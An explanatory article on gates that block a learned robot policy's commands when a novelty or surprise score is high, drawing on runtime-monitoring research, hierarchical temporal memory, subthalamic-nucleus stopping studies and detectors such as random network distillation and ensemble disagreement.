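# Suppressing a learned controller's output when its input is novel: how it works and how it fails

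## What does it mean to suppress a learned controller's output when its input is new?

A learned controller is a model, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors and brakes, and that learns to do so through training rather than following rules an engineer wrote. Robot arms, walking robots, drones and cars can all use one. Roboticists call the controller a policy, and they call motors, brakes and other parts that turn commands into physical action actuators. A policy tends to work well in situations that resemble its training and can fail abruptly in others. One remedy is to add a component that measures how unfamiliar or unexpected the current situation is, and to suppress the policy's command when that measurement is too high. A gate between the policy and the actuators lets each command through, blocks it, replaces it or weakens it. The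 fallback is what the machine does once the gate has suppressed a command, such as braking, standing still or running a simpler controller.

Work on such gates comes from communities that for a long time had little to do with each other. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts dependability engineers, who check whole systems against safety rules that experts wrote in advance, with machine-learning researchers, who look for statistical anomalies in a model's inputs. Neuroscientists came to the subject because an unexpected sight or sound briefly interrupts movement in people.

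### From sensor to motor

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a loop of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the surroundings, perception software turns the recordings into concepts the system can reason over, a planner predicts possible futures and picks a course of action, and low-level controllers carry it out. Many recent robot policies combine understanding and deciding in one network, which takes camera images and other sensor readings and directly outputs target positions or velocities.

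With a gate in place, each cycle of the control loop begins when the sensors deliver an observation. The policy computes a proposed command from it, and a detector computes a novelty score, a single number for how unfamiliar or unexpected the situation is. The gate takes the proposed command and the score and issues the command that the actuators carry out. The machine moves, its surroundings change, and the sensors deliver the next observation, which depends in part on the command the gate issued.

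Because of this feedback, errors can compound. A slightly wrong command moves the robot into a position slightly unlike anything in its training, where the next command is likely to be worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists compounding errors among the reasons policies fail outside their training distribution. The policies Agia studied predict a sequence of *h* actions, execute the first *k*, and only then observe again and compute a new sequence. If the detector runs only when the policy does, *k* commands reach the motors after a single check.

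### Why a policy needs a gate

A neural network returns a value for every input of the right shape. A camera image of thick smoke has as many pixels as an image of a tidy kitchen, so the policy maps either one to a set of motor commands. A designer could add "stop" to the possible commands, but the policy would have to learn from examples when to issue it, and the same difficulty would return for inputs unlike those examples. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) note that plain reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn a policy by trial and error, return an output no matter what they receive.

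Haider and colleagues trained a policy to control a simulated robot arm, with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper, that had to pick up a box and move it to a goal position. At each step the policy received 25 numbers describing the goal and the position and motion of the box and gripper, and it returned four numbers. Under training conditions it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. The researchers then froze the policy and doubled each dimension of the box. The policy still returned four numbers at every step, with no outward sign of a problem, but success fell to 14 runs in 100. In 52 runs the box dropped to the floor, or onto the table from a height of more than 10 centimetres.

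More training data helps, but Agia argues that everyday surroundings vary and change too much for any dataset to cover, so a deployed policy will eventually meet a situation it handles badly. According to Agia, even vision-language-action models (robot policies built on large models pretrained on images and text) remain sensitive to lighting, to the shape and position of objects, and to the wording of an instruction.

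Engineers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the data on which the model trained, and in-distribution otherwise. This boundary differs from that of the operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the makers intend the system to work. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic sign detector for a car developed for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail on a sign that is well represented in the training data, and therefore familiar by any comparison with that data, because the training settings that gave the best overall score happened to work poorly for that sign.

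### Novelty, surprise and epistemic uncertainty

The literature uses several words for what a gate should respond to. The differences between them matter for the gate's design, but papers often treat them as synonyms. Haider and colleagues, for instance, say they use "novel", "unknown" and "OOD" interchangeably.

Novelty is how much an input differs from what the system has met before, while surprise is how much an observation differs from what the system predicted. Wessel and Huber (2019), in *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, illustrate the difference with two everyday examples. An exotic animal that a zoo visitor has never seen before is novel but hardly surprising, since people expect to see unknown animals at a zoo. A familiar shirt in the fridge is surprising, even though the shirt is not novel.

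Novelty and surprise also require different mechanisms. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) treats novelty as the result of comparing an observation with memory, and surprise as the result of comparing it with a prediction. A system can therefore assess novelty as soon as an observation arrives. It can detect surprise only after it has formed an expectation and seen what happened, so a surprise signal always concerns a step the system has already taken. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, defines the difference formally. Surprise is a property of a transition and measures how unexpected the next state is, given the current state, the chosen action and a world model, which is a learned model of how states and actions lead to new states. Novelty is a property of a state and measures how rarely that state has occurred, regardless of what the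 world model predicted.

Barto and colleagues also object to the machine learning practice of treating an input as novel when its estimated probability is low. An event that happened once, years ago, may be very improbable yet instantly recognisable. They accept the method as engineering, but not as an account of what novelty is. The objection is fair, but it may matter less for a gate than for psychology, because the policy has had little practice in a situation that occurred once in the training data.

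Haider and colleagues' robot arm experiment parallels the zoo and fridge examples. A box near the edge of the table is in an unusual place but behaves normally, while a box twenty times heavier than usual looks normal until the arm begins to move it. A detector that compared single observations with stored training data caught 92% of the dangerous events with the misplaced box in time to prevent them, but only 10% of those with the heavy box. A detector that predicted the next state and measured the error caught 75% and 43%, respectively. Both detectors also raised a great many needless alarms, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is in the direction the definitions suggest.

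Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains both with a coin you have just been handed. After a handful of flips, you still do not know whether the coin is fair or biased towards heads. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a thousand more flips would remove most of it. The next flip would still be random, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The example also shows why epistemic uncertainty needs a separate name from novelty and surprise, because you can be unsure whether a coin is fair even though coins are familiar and landing heads is unsurprising.

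This distinction is useful for a gate. A drone policy trained in gusty wind should not be distrusted just because it cannot predict the next gust, but a policy that has never flown in wind lacks knowledge it needs. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so what had looked like randomness would turn out to be missing knowledge. Which label applies depends on the model used to analyse the problem.

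### The general scheme

Almost every design fits a short formula. At each step, let *u* be the command that the policy proposes, *s* the novelty score, *θ* (theta) a threshold, *b* the fallback command and *m* the command that the actuators execute. The simplest gate follows the rule

*m* = *u* if *s* ≤ *θ*, and *m* = *b* if *s* > *θ*.

A more general version mixes the two commands,

*m* = (1 − *g*) · *u* + *g* · *b*,

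where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with *s*. If *g* jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, the formula reduces to the simple rule, and the gate is all-or-nothing; if *g* climbs gradually, the gate is graded. A mixture only makes sense where the two commands are quantities that one can average, such as speeds. It would be of little use for a choice between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right.

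The designer of a gate chooses a score *s*, a threshold *θ* and a fallback to use when the gate intervenes. The score may measure novelty, surprise, epistemic uncertainty or some blend of them. If *θ* is very high, the gate never intervenes and the machine runs on its policy alone, and if *θ* is very low, it runs on its fallback alone, so the useful settings lie in between.

What the system should do instead depends heavily on the machine. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets a robot arm's motion command to zero and locks its joint brakes, although that alarm comes from a monitor on a learned safety certificate rather than from a novelty score. A walking robot can't stop this way in mid-stride, and the humanoid in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches to a separate balancing policy. Hodge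 and colleagues add that an alarm may call in a human, but the system's architecture must allow for the handover from the start. Haider and colleagues say that detection is useless without a fallback that can keep the system in a safe state.

### Four outcomes

At any given moment the policy would either have coped or have failed, and the gate either intervenes or does not.

| | Policy would have coped | Policy would have failed |
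|---|---|---|
| **Gate lets the command through** | Correct pass | Miss |
| **Gate intervenes** | False alarm | Correct stop |

A miss reduces safety, because the machine carries out a command that leads to failure. A false alarm reduces availability, the system's ability to carry out its mission. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) measure these effects in three ways, each averaged over the situations in which the system should work. Safety Gain is the safety of the system with the monitor minus its safety without it. Residual Hazard is the safety that a perfect model would achieve minus the safety of the monitored system. Availability Cost is the mission reward that the system loses because of the monitor. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored model.

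A measure of safety alone would be easy to satisfy. In one common way of scoring monitors for image classifiers, which Guerin and colleagues express in their own terms, safety suffers only when the classifier errs and the monitor raises no alarm. A monitor that raised an alarm on every image would get a perfect safety score, but the system would never do anything. This scoring method also treats needless interventions as harmless, whereas Guerin and colleagues' general measures allow for stops that create danger.

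Scoring is more complicated for robots because the detector is judged on a whole run, not a single image. Agia counts a correct detection if the detector raises an alarm at any step of a run in which the policy fails, and a correct pass only if it raises no alarm at any step of a run in which the policy succeeds. Even in a long successful run, one false alarm counts against the detector.

An alarm can also be correct but come too late to prevent a dangerous event, which makes it in effect a miss. To find the latest step at which stopping would still help, Haider and colleagues replayed every run that had ended in a dangerous event, making the arm hold still from progressively earlier steps until the event no longer occurred. With the oversized box, holding still could have prevented 51 of the 52 events, but the arm had to stop about 13 steps before the event on average. When the box was moving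 across the table by itself, holding still could have prevented only 27 of 68 events, presumably because the box kept moving whatever the arm did.

On a real machine, a correct stop and a false alarm can look the same, because nobody sees what the policy would have done without the intervention. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, therefore favours tests that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor and compare the results, which is possible in simulation.

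### Trust in the model and safety of the action

A novelty gate tests whether the policy can be relied on in the present situation, not whether the command it outputs is safe. A delivery robot's policy may output a dangerous command in a familiar scene, such as driving at full speed into a glass door the robot has passed a thousand times. It may also output a harmless command in a new scene, such as rolling slowly across a carpet of a colour the robot has never encountered. Other safeguards check the command itself, for example by predicting where it would take the machine and overriding it if the result lies outside a set of permitted states. Haider and colleagues observe that researchers mostly test such methods in the policy's training environment, so it is unclear how well they work when conditions change.

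Unfamiliarity also doesn't determine whether the model will make a mistake. A model may generalise well to some unfamiliar inputs and fail on some familiar ones. Dario and colleagues, who work on a system that finds the runway in images during a landing, distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions, those that check the distance from the training data, and those that try to detect failures of the model itself. They cite Guerin and others for the point that distance from the training data is at best a rough proxy for model error.

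Some designs therefore run more than one test. The monitor in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* computes a value that predicts whether the robot can still recover its balance, and an estimate of that prediction's uncertainty. It hands control to the balancing policy if the predicted value passes −0.2, which means a fall is likely, or if the uncertainty exceeds 0.2. High uncertainty triggers the switch even when the monitor predicts that the robot will stay on its feet.

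## How do brains and brain-based models turn surprise into a stop?

An unexpected noise can make a person hesitate mid-movement and a mouse stop drinking. To imitate this, an engineer needs to know how a nervous system detects an unexpected event and how the resulting signal reaches the muscles. Separate lines of research address these two steps. Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), an algorithm modelled on the neocortex, describes in detail how cells might register surprise but includes no mechanism for stopping movement. Experiments on the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, have identified part of the brain's stopping mechanism, though they reveal little about how the brain computes surprise.

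### Bursting in hierarchical temporal memory

Numenta developed HTM as a model of the neocortex, the sheet of tissue that handles perception, language and planning in mammals. Its basic unit is the minicolumn, a small stack of model cells that all receive the same sensory input. Each input activates only a few minicolumns. *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2016) simulated a network of 2,048 minicolumns with 32 cells each, and every input activated 40 minicolumns.

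In HTM, the input alone determines which minicolumns respond, but which cells fire within them depends on what came before. Numenta's *Hierarchical Temporal Memory including HTM Cortical Learning Algorithms* (2011) gives the example of "ate" and "eight", which sound identical but lead a listener to expect different things after "I ate" and "I have eight". Both words activate the same minicolumns but different cells within them.

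Context has this effect by priming cells. Through its connections to other cells in the network, each cell learns to recognise the patterns of activity that usually come just before its own. These patterns raise the cell's voltage, but not enough to make it fire. If the expected input then arrives, the primed cell fires slightly sooner than its neighbours and inhibits them. With one primed cell in each of the 40 active minicolumns, 40 cells fire. If a minicolumn has no primed cell, no cell fires early enough to inhibit the others, so all 32 fire in a burst. A completely unexpected input therefore activates 1,280 cells instead of 40.

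Bursting also changes what the network predicts next. Suppose it has learned two sequences, ABCD and XBCY, and B arrives without any context. The minicolumns for B burst, so the cells for "B after A" and "B after X" fire together and prime the cells for C in both sequences. When C arrives, both sets of primed cells fire, and the network predicts both D and Y. Numenta explains that after an unexpected input "all possible interpretations are valid". Later inputs narrow the possibilities again.

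Recent models still use this rule. *A Neuromorphic Model of Learning Meaningful Sequences with Long-Term Memory* (2025) uses it unchanged. In *A brain-inspired sequence learning model based on a logic*, a minicolumn without context activates all its neurons because the event could belong to any of the sequences those neurons represent.

### From bursts to a novelty score

HTM does not produce a novelty score by itself. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, derived one by comparing the minicolumns that are active now with those that the network predicted one step earlier:

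*s* = 1 − (active minicolumns that the network predicted) / (all active minicolumns).

If 40 minicolumns are active and the network predicted 30 of them, the other 10 burst and the score is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. The score ranges from 0 for a perfectly predicted input to 1 for a completely unpredicted one. Each minicolumn bursts independently of the others, so the score can take many values in between and could drive a graded gate as well as an all-or-nothing one.

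A fixed threshold on this score works badly when the world is noisy. Ahmad and Purdy give the example of a server whose response time is usually short but jumps at random now and then. Every jump is unpredicted and scores high, yet occasional jumps are normal for that server. They therefore calculate a second quantity, the anomaly likelihood, which compares recent scores with the model's own record:

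*L* = 1 − *Q*((*m*₁ − *m*₂) / *σ*).

*m*₁ is the average of the last few scores, *m*₂ and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over a much longer history, and *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies at least *z* standard deviations above its mean. Ahmad and Purdy averaged the last 10 scores, used the last 8,000 as the history, and raised an alarm when *L* came within 0.00001 of 1, which happens when the recent average is about 4.3 standard deviations above the long-term mean.

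For example, a noisy stream might have a long-term mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. One completely unpredicted input among nine ordinary ones would raise the recent average to 0.19, which is less than one standard deviation above the mean and too low to set off the alarm. Five such inputs out of ten would raise it to 0.55, which is enough. On a cleaner stream, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a single unpredicted input would set off the alarm.

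When the method is used as a gate, this tolerance of noise delays the stop. Ahmad and Purdy designed the method for servers and share prices, and in their stock-trading example each data point covers five minutes. With the delay from the noisy example, a robot arm that receives ten commands a second would run for half a second and execute five commands before the alarm.

Most tests of the score have used such data streams. On a benchmark of 58 streams, Ahmad and Purdy's detector scored 65.3 out of 100, ahead of a detector from Twitter at 47.1, although Numenta also created the benchmark. Outside the company, Riganelli, Saltarel and colleagues (2021), in *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, injected faults into a cloud telephone system and tried 72 configurations of a failure predictor built on HTM. The configuration with the best balance predicted 92% of the failures,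 but 35% of its warnings were false. Because the system also produced anomalies during normal operation, the predictor needed another model between the HTM scores and the warnings to learn which combinations of anomalies were harmless. A more recent design, *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025), pairs HTM's anomaly likelihood with statistical tests for gradual changes in the data.

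### Too many predictions, too little surprise

HTM can make several predictions at once, and its score is zero if any of them comes true. Ahmad and Purdy present this as a strength, since a sequence that can branch in two directions should not set off an alarm whichever way it goes. But it also means that a gate using this score can't detect uncertainty about which prediction will come true. For example, a delivery robot's model may have often seen pedestrians at a kerb, some of whom waited while others stepped into the road. The model predicts both, so the score is zero when a pedestrian steps out, even though the robot's policy may have committed to driving on.

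In the ABCD example, the surprise signal lasts only one step, although the uncertainty continues. When B arrives without context, it scores 1. The network then predicts C, which comes next in both sequences, so C scores 0. The network still cannot distinguish the two sequences, so it predicts both D and Y, and either one scores 0. The signal ends this early partly because the burst at B primed so many cells.

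If a network makes enough predictions at once, even an input that matches none of them looks partly familiar. According to Numenta, if each input activates 2% of the minicolumns, 20 simultaneous predictions can leave a primed cell in 40% of them. An unrelated input that activates 40 minicolumns would then hit about 16 predicted ones by chance and score 0.6 instead of 1. Fifty predictions that did not overlap would cover every minicolumn, so every input would score 0. Hawkins and Ahmad state that a network can predict dozens of patterns at once without confusing them. They are concerned with whether it recognises a predicted input correctly, whereas a gate depends on how it responds to an unpredicted one.

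A designer could recover some of the lost information by counting the minicolumns that contain a primed cell before the next input arrives. A high count would mean that the model is predicting many different inputs, a sign of uncertainty that the anomaly score leaves out.

Predictions can also affect what the network recognises. In standard HTM, the input alone selects the active minicolumns, and predictions only determine which cells fire inside them. In *Encoding Reality*, Byrne (2015) proposed a variant in which each cell adds its predictive input to its sensory input before the cells compete to represent the current moment. This should help the network recognise an expected object that is noisy or partly hidden. It could also make the network interpret an ambiguous input as what it expected, and a gate that relied on the resulting score would then miss some surprises.

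The score also fades with experience. HTM learns continuously, and Ahmad and Purdy note that after a lasting change the score returns to zero as the model adapts. This is convenient for monitoring a server, but a detector on a robot may adapt to a hazard and stop flagging it.

### Why a burst is not a brake

Surprise makes an HTM network more active and does not by itself stop any output. The primed cell silences its neighbours when a prediction is correct, and a burst happens because that inhibition is missing. HTM's rules for bursting also contain no connection to a motor system, so anyone who wants surprise to halt a machine has to add one. Some proposals for artificial agents do this by feeding the anomaly score to a gate.

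HTM uses surprise for interpretation. Kawakami (2025), in *Finding Similar Objects and Active Inference for Surprise in Numenta Neocortex Model*, extends a later version of Numenta's theory with an algorithm that infers the cause of a surprise, although he says his algorithms are limited and not based on brain experiments. A robot could also use such an algorithm, because it may not need to stop for long if it can work out why its prediction failed.

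An older theory, adaptive resonance theory, did build suppression into the response to surprise. Stephen Grossberg and Gail Carpenter developed it in the 1970s and 1980s to explain how a network can learn new categories without overwriting old ones. An input first activates the category that seems to fit it best. The network then compares the input with the pattern stored for that category. In the simplest version, the match is the share of the input's active features that also belong to the stored pattern. If the match falls below a threshold called vigilance, a reset signal suppresses the active category and the network tries another. If none fits, the network starts a new one.

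If an input has ten active features and the stored pattern contains seven of them, the match is 0.7. With vigilance at 0.6 the network accepts the category, and with vigilance at 0.8 it resets. One minus the match, 0.3, resembles HTM's anomaly score, and the reset resembles an all-or-nothing gate. But the reset suppresses an interpretation of the input rather than a movement, and the network immediately searches for a better interpretation. The brain itself does have a mechanism that suppresses movement.

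### The subthalamic nucleus and the startled listener

The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, help control movement. Their output cells inhibit the thalamus, a relay that helps drive activity in the cortex. The subthalamic nucleus excites these output cells, so a rise in its activity should strengthen the inhibition and weaken the drive behind a movement. Like a block on a robot's motor commands, this inhibition acts on the path to the muscles and does not need to change the plan for the movement.

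Stopping also seems to affect much of the body at once. When people stop one body part on command, the pathways to other muscles also become less excitable, even when those muscles are at rest. Earlier work by Wessel and others found the same broad suppression about 150 milliseconds after a surprising event.

Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, tested whether this brake also interrupts thought. Twenty volunteers memorised a string of consonants, held it in mind for a couple of seconds, and then answered a question about it. Shortly before the question they heard a sound, which was a familiar tone in 80% of trials and a snatch of birdsong in the other 20%. They answered 77.9% of the questions correctly after the tone and 71.4% after the birdsong. A second group of 20 showed a similar drop, from 80% to 75.4%.

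Each birdsong played only once, so every one was novel, but the songs became less surprising as the volunteers got used to hearing birds. The researchers estimated surprise in each trial from how much the latest sound changed the calculated probability of hearing birdsong. On average, the songs before wrong answers were more surprising than those before right ones. The disruption therefore followed surprise rather than novelty, as Wessel and Huber distinguish them.

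To connect the disruption with the brake, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp of the second group during the memory task and during a stop-signal task, in which people start a response and have to cancel it if a signal appears. The researchers adjusted the signal's delay so that people stopped about half the time, and estimated that stopping took 237 milliseconds. They then statistically separated the recordings into independent sources and picked out the one whose activity began earlier when people stopped successfully than when they failed. This source also became more active after birdsong. In the 14 volunteers with enough usable trials, its activity statistically accounted for part of the link between surprise and forgetting.

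The scalp is far from the subthalamic nucleus, so Wessel and colleagues also recorded from seven people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes implanted there. Activity in the nucleus rose after birdsong in all seven. It rose more when a very surprising sound preceded a wrong answer, and this difference appeared within about 150 milliseconds, which matches the timing of the broad motor suppression.

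These recordings link surprise, stopping and forgetting to the same brain activity, but they cannot show that the nucleus caused the forgetting. The patients also had a disease that affects the basal ganglia. To test cause and effect, researchers have to switch the nucleus on and off, which they have done in mice.

### Switching the brake on and off

In *Causal role for the subthalamic nucleus in interrupting behavior*, Fife, Gutierrez-Reed and colleagues (2017) used optogenetics, which makes chosen nerve cells respond to light. They gave mice sweetened strawberry milk and recorded every lick. In a third of the licking bouts, a laser activated the subthalamic nucleus right after the second lick. A single 50-millisecond pulse made more bouts end at exactly two licks. When the mouse kept licking, the gap before its third lick tended to be longer. The mice did not start fewer bouts over the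 session, which suggests they did not find the stimulation unpleasant.

In the second experiment, the researchers instead startled the mice with a sound and a light shortly after the second lick, and in half of these trials they used a laser to inhibit the nucleus beforehand. Surprise cut many bouts short. Inhibiting the nucleus weakened this effect but did not eliminate it, and inhibition without surprise did not change licking. In a pilot test with three mice, the effect of surprise declined over several days as the animals got used to it.

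Fife and colleagues conclude that the nucleus is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of interruption. Their evidence that it is sufficient is strong, though they note that the laser may have triggered some other movement that competed with licking. The result does not establish that the nucleus is necessary, because some interruption remained when they tried to silence it. Either the laser did not fully silence the nucleus or surprise can also interrupt licking by another route.

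The same laboratory then tested a memory task. In *Activation of Subthalamic Nucleus Stop Circuit Disrupts Cognitive Performance*, Heston, Friedman and colleagues (2020) trained mice to poke their nose into whichever of three holes lit up, wait three seconds, and then choose the same hole again for a sugar reward. A familiar tone sounded half a second before the mice could respond. When the researchers replaced the tone with a burst of white noise and a light, the mice earned fewer rewards, mostly because they more often failed to respond within the eight seconds allowed. They also took longer to make correct choices.

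White noise with a light is more intense than a tone, so the researchers checked whether intensity alone explained the effect. They trained other mice with the noise and surprised them with the tone. Performance still fell, but by less. An unexpected stimulus was therefore enough to disrupt the mice, and a more intense one disrupted them more.

Activating the nucleus for a quarter of a second, without any surprise, produced much the same pattern of missed responses and slower correct ones. The animals that lost the most rewards to stimulation also tended to lose the most to surprise, which supports the idea that the two effects share a mechanism. Inhibiting the nucleus supported that idea only in part, because it greatly reduced the slowing after a surprise but left the extra errors unchanged. Inhibition also lowered the reward rate a little, with or without a surprise.

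| Manipulation in mice | Effect on speed or interruption | Effect on the memory task |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise alone | Shorter licking bouts, slower correct choices | Fewer rewards, more missed responses |
| Activating the nucleus | Shorter licking bouts, slower correct choices | Fewer rewards, more missed responses |
| Inhibiting the nucleus during surprise | Less interruption of licking, much less slowing | No reduction in the errors caused by surprise |

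The result complicates the claim that surprise interrupts movement and thought through the same mechanism. If the nucleus were responsible for both, inhibiting it should have reduced the errors as well as the slowing. Heston and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The inhibition may have been incomplete, or the nucleus may normally help the mice by delaying a choice until they have enough information. In that case, silencing it would have removed one source of errors and added another. Stimulation also made the mice turn their heads briefly. The size of the turn did not predict how badly an animal performed, but the researchers could not rule out that the movement contributed to the errors.

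### A pause before a cancellation

Researchers also disagree about what the brake does once surprise has triggered it. In 2017 the neuroscientists Robert Schmidt and Joshua Berke used recordings from rats to propose that stopping has two stages. The first is a fast, general pause through the subthalamic nucleus. This gives a slower process, through a different group of cells in the basal ganglia, time to cancel the particular action that is no longer wanted. If nothing needs cancelling, the action can continue.

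This account fits the licking experiment fairly well, because some bouts ended after the laser pulse while others only paused. It also suggests that the activity Wessel and colleagues found in scalp recordings, both during stopping and after birdsong, might reflect a general pause that any striking event triggers, rather than the cancellation of a specific action. Surprise and deliberate stopping would then share only the first stage.

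A gate can use a crude novelty score to trigger a pause within a step or two, because pausing doesn't require knowing what has gone wrong. But the score does not provide the judgement about the new situation needed to cancel the right action. A machine built on the two-stage account would slow down at once, gather more observations, and only then decide whether to abandon its plan.

### From mice to machines

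The biological response is fast for a nervous system, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about two metres in 150 milliseconds. How fast a gate must act depends on the machine, and an electronic detector may be faster or slower than a brain.

The pause is also short and ends without any outside signal, as it did when the mice in the licking experiment went back to their milk. In the simplest gate, by contrast, the fallback stays in control while the score is above the threshold. If the machine has stopped in front of the unfamiliar object that triggered the alarm, the score may never fall, so the designer needs a separate rule for when to resume.

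Broad suppression spares the brain from working out which movement is at fault, but in these experiments it also led to forgotten letters and missed rewards. A machine need not have the same problems, because a gate between the policy and the actuators can block a command without changing the policy's memory of its task. A different problem may arise if the policy has planned a sequence of actions and continues as though the machine had carried out the blocked ones.

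More importantly for robots, none of these experiments measured whether stopping prevented harm. The birdsong, white noise and flashing lights were harmless, and the people and mice would have done better to ignore them. Neuroscientists have good reason to think that pausing helps an animal that hears a predator. But a mouse that stops licking is already in a safe position, whereas a drone or walking robot that stops moving may crash or fall.

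## How does a machine measure novelty before it acts?

Before a robot moves, its latest observation and the command its policy proposes are available, but the command's effect is not. HTM, the cortical model described above, compares each input with a prediction from one step earlier. Detectors built for robots also make other comparisons. Some compare the observation with familiar ones, some compare several models with one another, and some compare several commands that the same policy might issue.

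Most of these detectors work on a compact description of the observation rather than on the camera image itself. A learned network called an encoder produces this description, which is called the latent state and written *z* below. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called FIPER. In one of the tasks used to test it, the encoder reduces an image of 786,432 values to a latent state of 64 numbers.

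### Distance from familiar observations

The most direct measure of novelty is the distance between the current observation and the nearest one in the training data. Random network distillation produces a similar measure without storing the data. Researchers first used it to encourage reinforcement learning agents to explore.

The designer first creates a neural network *R* with random weights and never trains it. It turns every latent state into a list of numbers that have no meaning. The designer then trains a second network, the predictor *P*, to reproduce the output of *R*, but only on latent states from familiar situations. When the robot runs, both networks receive the current latent state, and the novelty score is the distance between their outputs:

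*s* = ‖*P*(*z*) − *R*(*z*)‖.

Suppose both networks return two numbers. In a familiar scene the random network might return (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor (0.3, −1.1), which gives a score of 0.1. In an unfamiliar scene they might return (0.9, 0.4) and (0.1, 1.0), which gives a score of 1.0. The predictor was not trained to match the random network on scenes like the second, so its prediction there is poor.

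Training requires only successful runs. Römer and colleagues used 50 per task in simulation and 10 per task on real robots. So few runs were enough because they reused the policy's own encoder and trained only the predictor that takes its output. They also tried feeding raw images to the two networks, which worked significantly worse. Raw images contain a lot of visual detail irrelevant to the task, and the encoder has already learned to discard much of it. But the score can't register a hazard if the encoder discards that too.

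This kind of score depends on how things look, so it may miss a change that is not yet visible. In one of Römer and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm folds a rope into a pretzel. The researchers sometimes rotated the rope about its own axis beforehand, which changes how it bends. The rotation is not apparent in the camera images until the robot has laid down one end and the rope springs back.

Reconstruction error is a simpler relative. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an observation *o* and then rebuilds it as *ô* (o-hat), and the score is the difference between the two:

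*s* = ‖*o* − *ô*‖.

An autoencoder trained only on familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones poorly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score. This method needs no random network and no failed runs, and an engineer can look at the rebuilt image to see which part is wrong. But the score includes the error at every pixel, so new wallpaper behind the robot can raise it as much as a new object in the gripper. The autoencoder may also rebuild an unfamiliar object well if the object consists of familiar edges and colours.

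Both scores depend only on the situation, not on the proposed command. If a robot stands in front of an unfamiliar machine, each score is the same whether the proposed command is to back away or to reach inside.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that learn the same task from the same data but start from different random weights. The models should give similar answers where data are plentiful, but where data are missing they may differ because no data constrain their outputs. Their disagreement can therefore be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

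*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this idea to a world model. Each network in the ensemble takes the current latent state and the proposed command and predicts the next latent state as a bell curve. The centre is the most likely next state, and the width is the amount of randomness to expect. Training requires recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, a command and the state that followed. The ensemble itself needs no labels marking which runs failed.

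Seo and colleagues object that simply measuring the variance of the networks' best guesses mixes uncertainty from too little data with noise in the outcomes. If the outcome of an action varies a lot, each network has to estimate the average from noisy examples, so the guesses will scatter somewhat even where the networks were trained on plenty of data.

The Jensen-Rényi divergence corrects for this. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the distributions that the *n* networks predict, the score is the entropy of their mixture minus their average entropy:

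*s* = *H*((*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*) − (*H*(*p*₁) + … + *H*(*p*ₙ))/*n*.

The mixture is the distribution you get by picking one of the networks at random and drawing an outcome from its prediction. Its entropy includes both the randomness within each network's prediction and the differences among the predictions. The second term measures only the randomness within the predictions, so subtracting it leaves the disagreement among the networks. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and the score is zero, however noisy the world is.

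Seo and colleagues use quadratic Rényi entropy, *H*(*p*) = −log ∫ *p*(*z*)² d*z*. It has an exact formula when *p* is a mixture of bell curves, so the robot does not have to estimate it from thousands of random samples.

An example shows how the divergence differs from variance. Suppose two networks predict where a box will end up after a push, and the centres of their predicted curves are 2 centimetres apart. The variance of the centres is 1 square centimetre, however much noise the networks predict. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, the curves hardly overlap and the divergence is 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two equally wide curves. If both predict a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the curves almost coincide and the divergence is 0.02, because the 2-centimetre gap is small compared with the predicted noise.

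The correction depends on each network estimating the noise accurately. If all of them predict very wide curves in an unfamiliar situation, the formula gives their disagreement little weight, and the score falls when it should rise. The formula also uses only one bell curve per network, which fits poorly when a push can have two distinct results, such as a block sliding or toppling.

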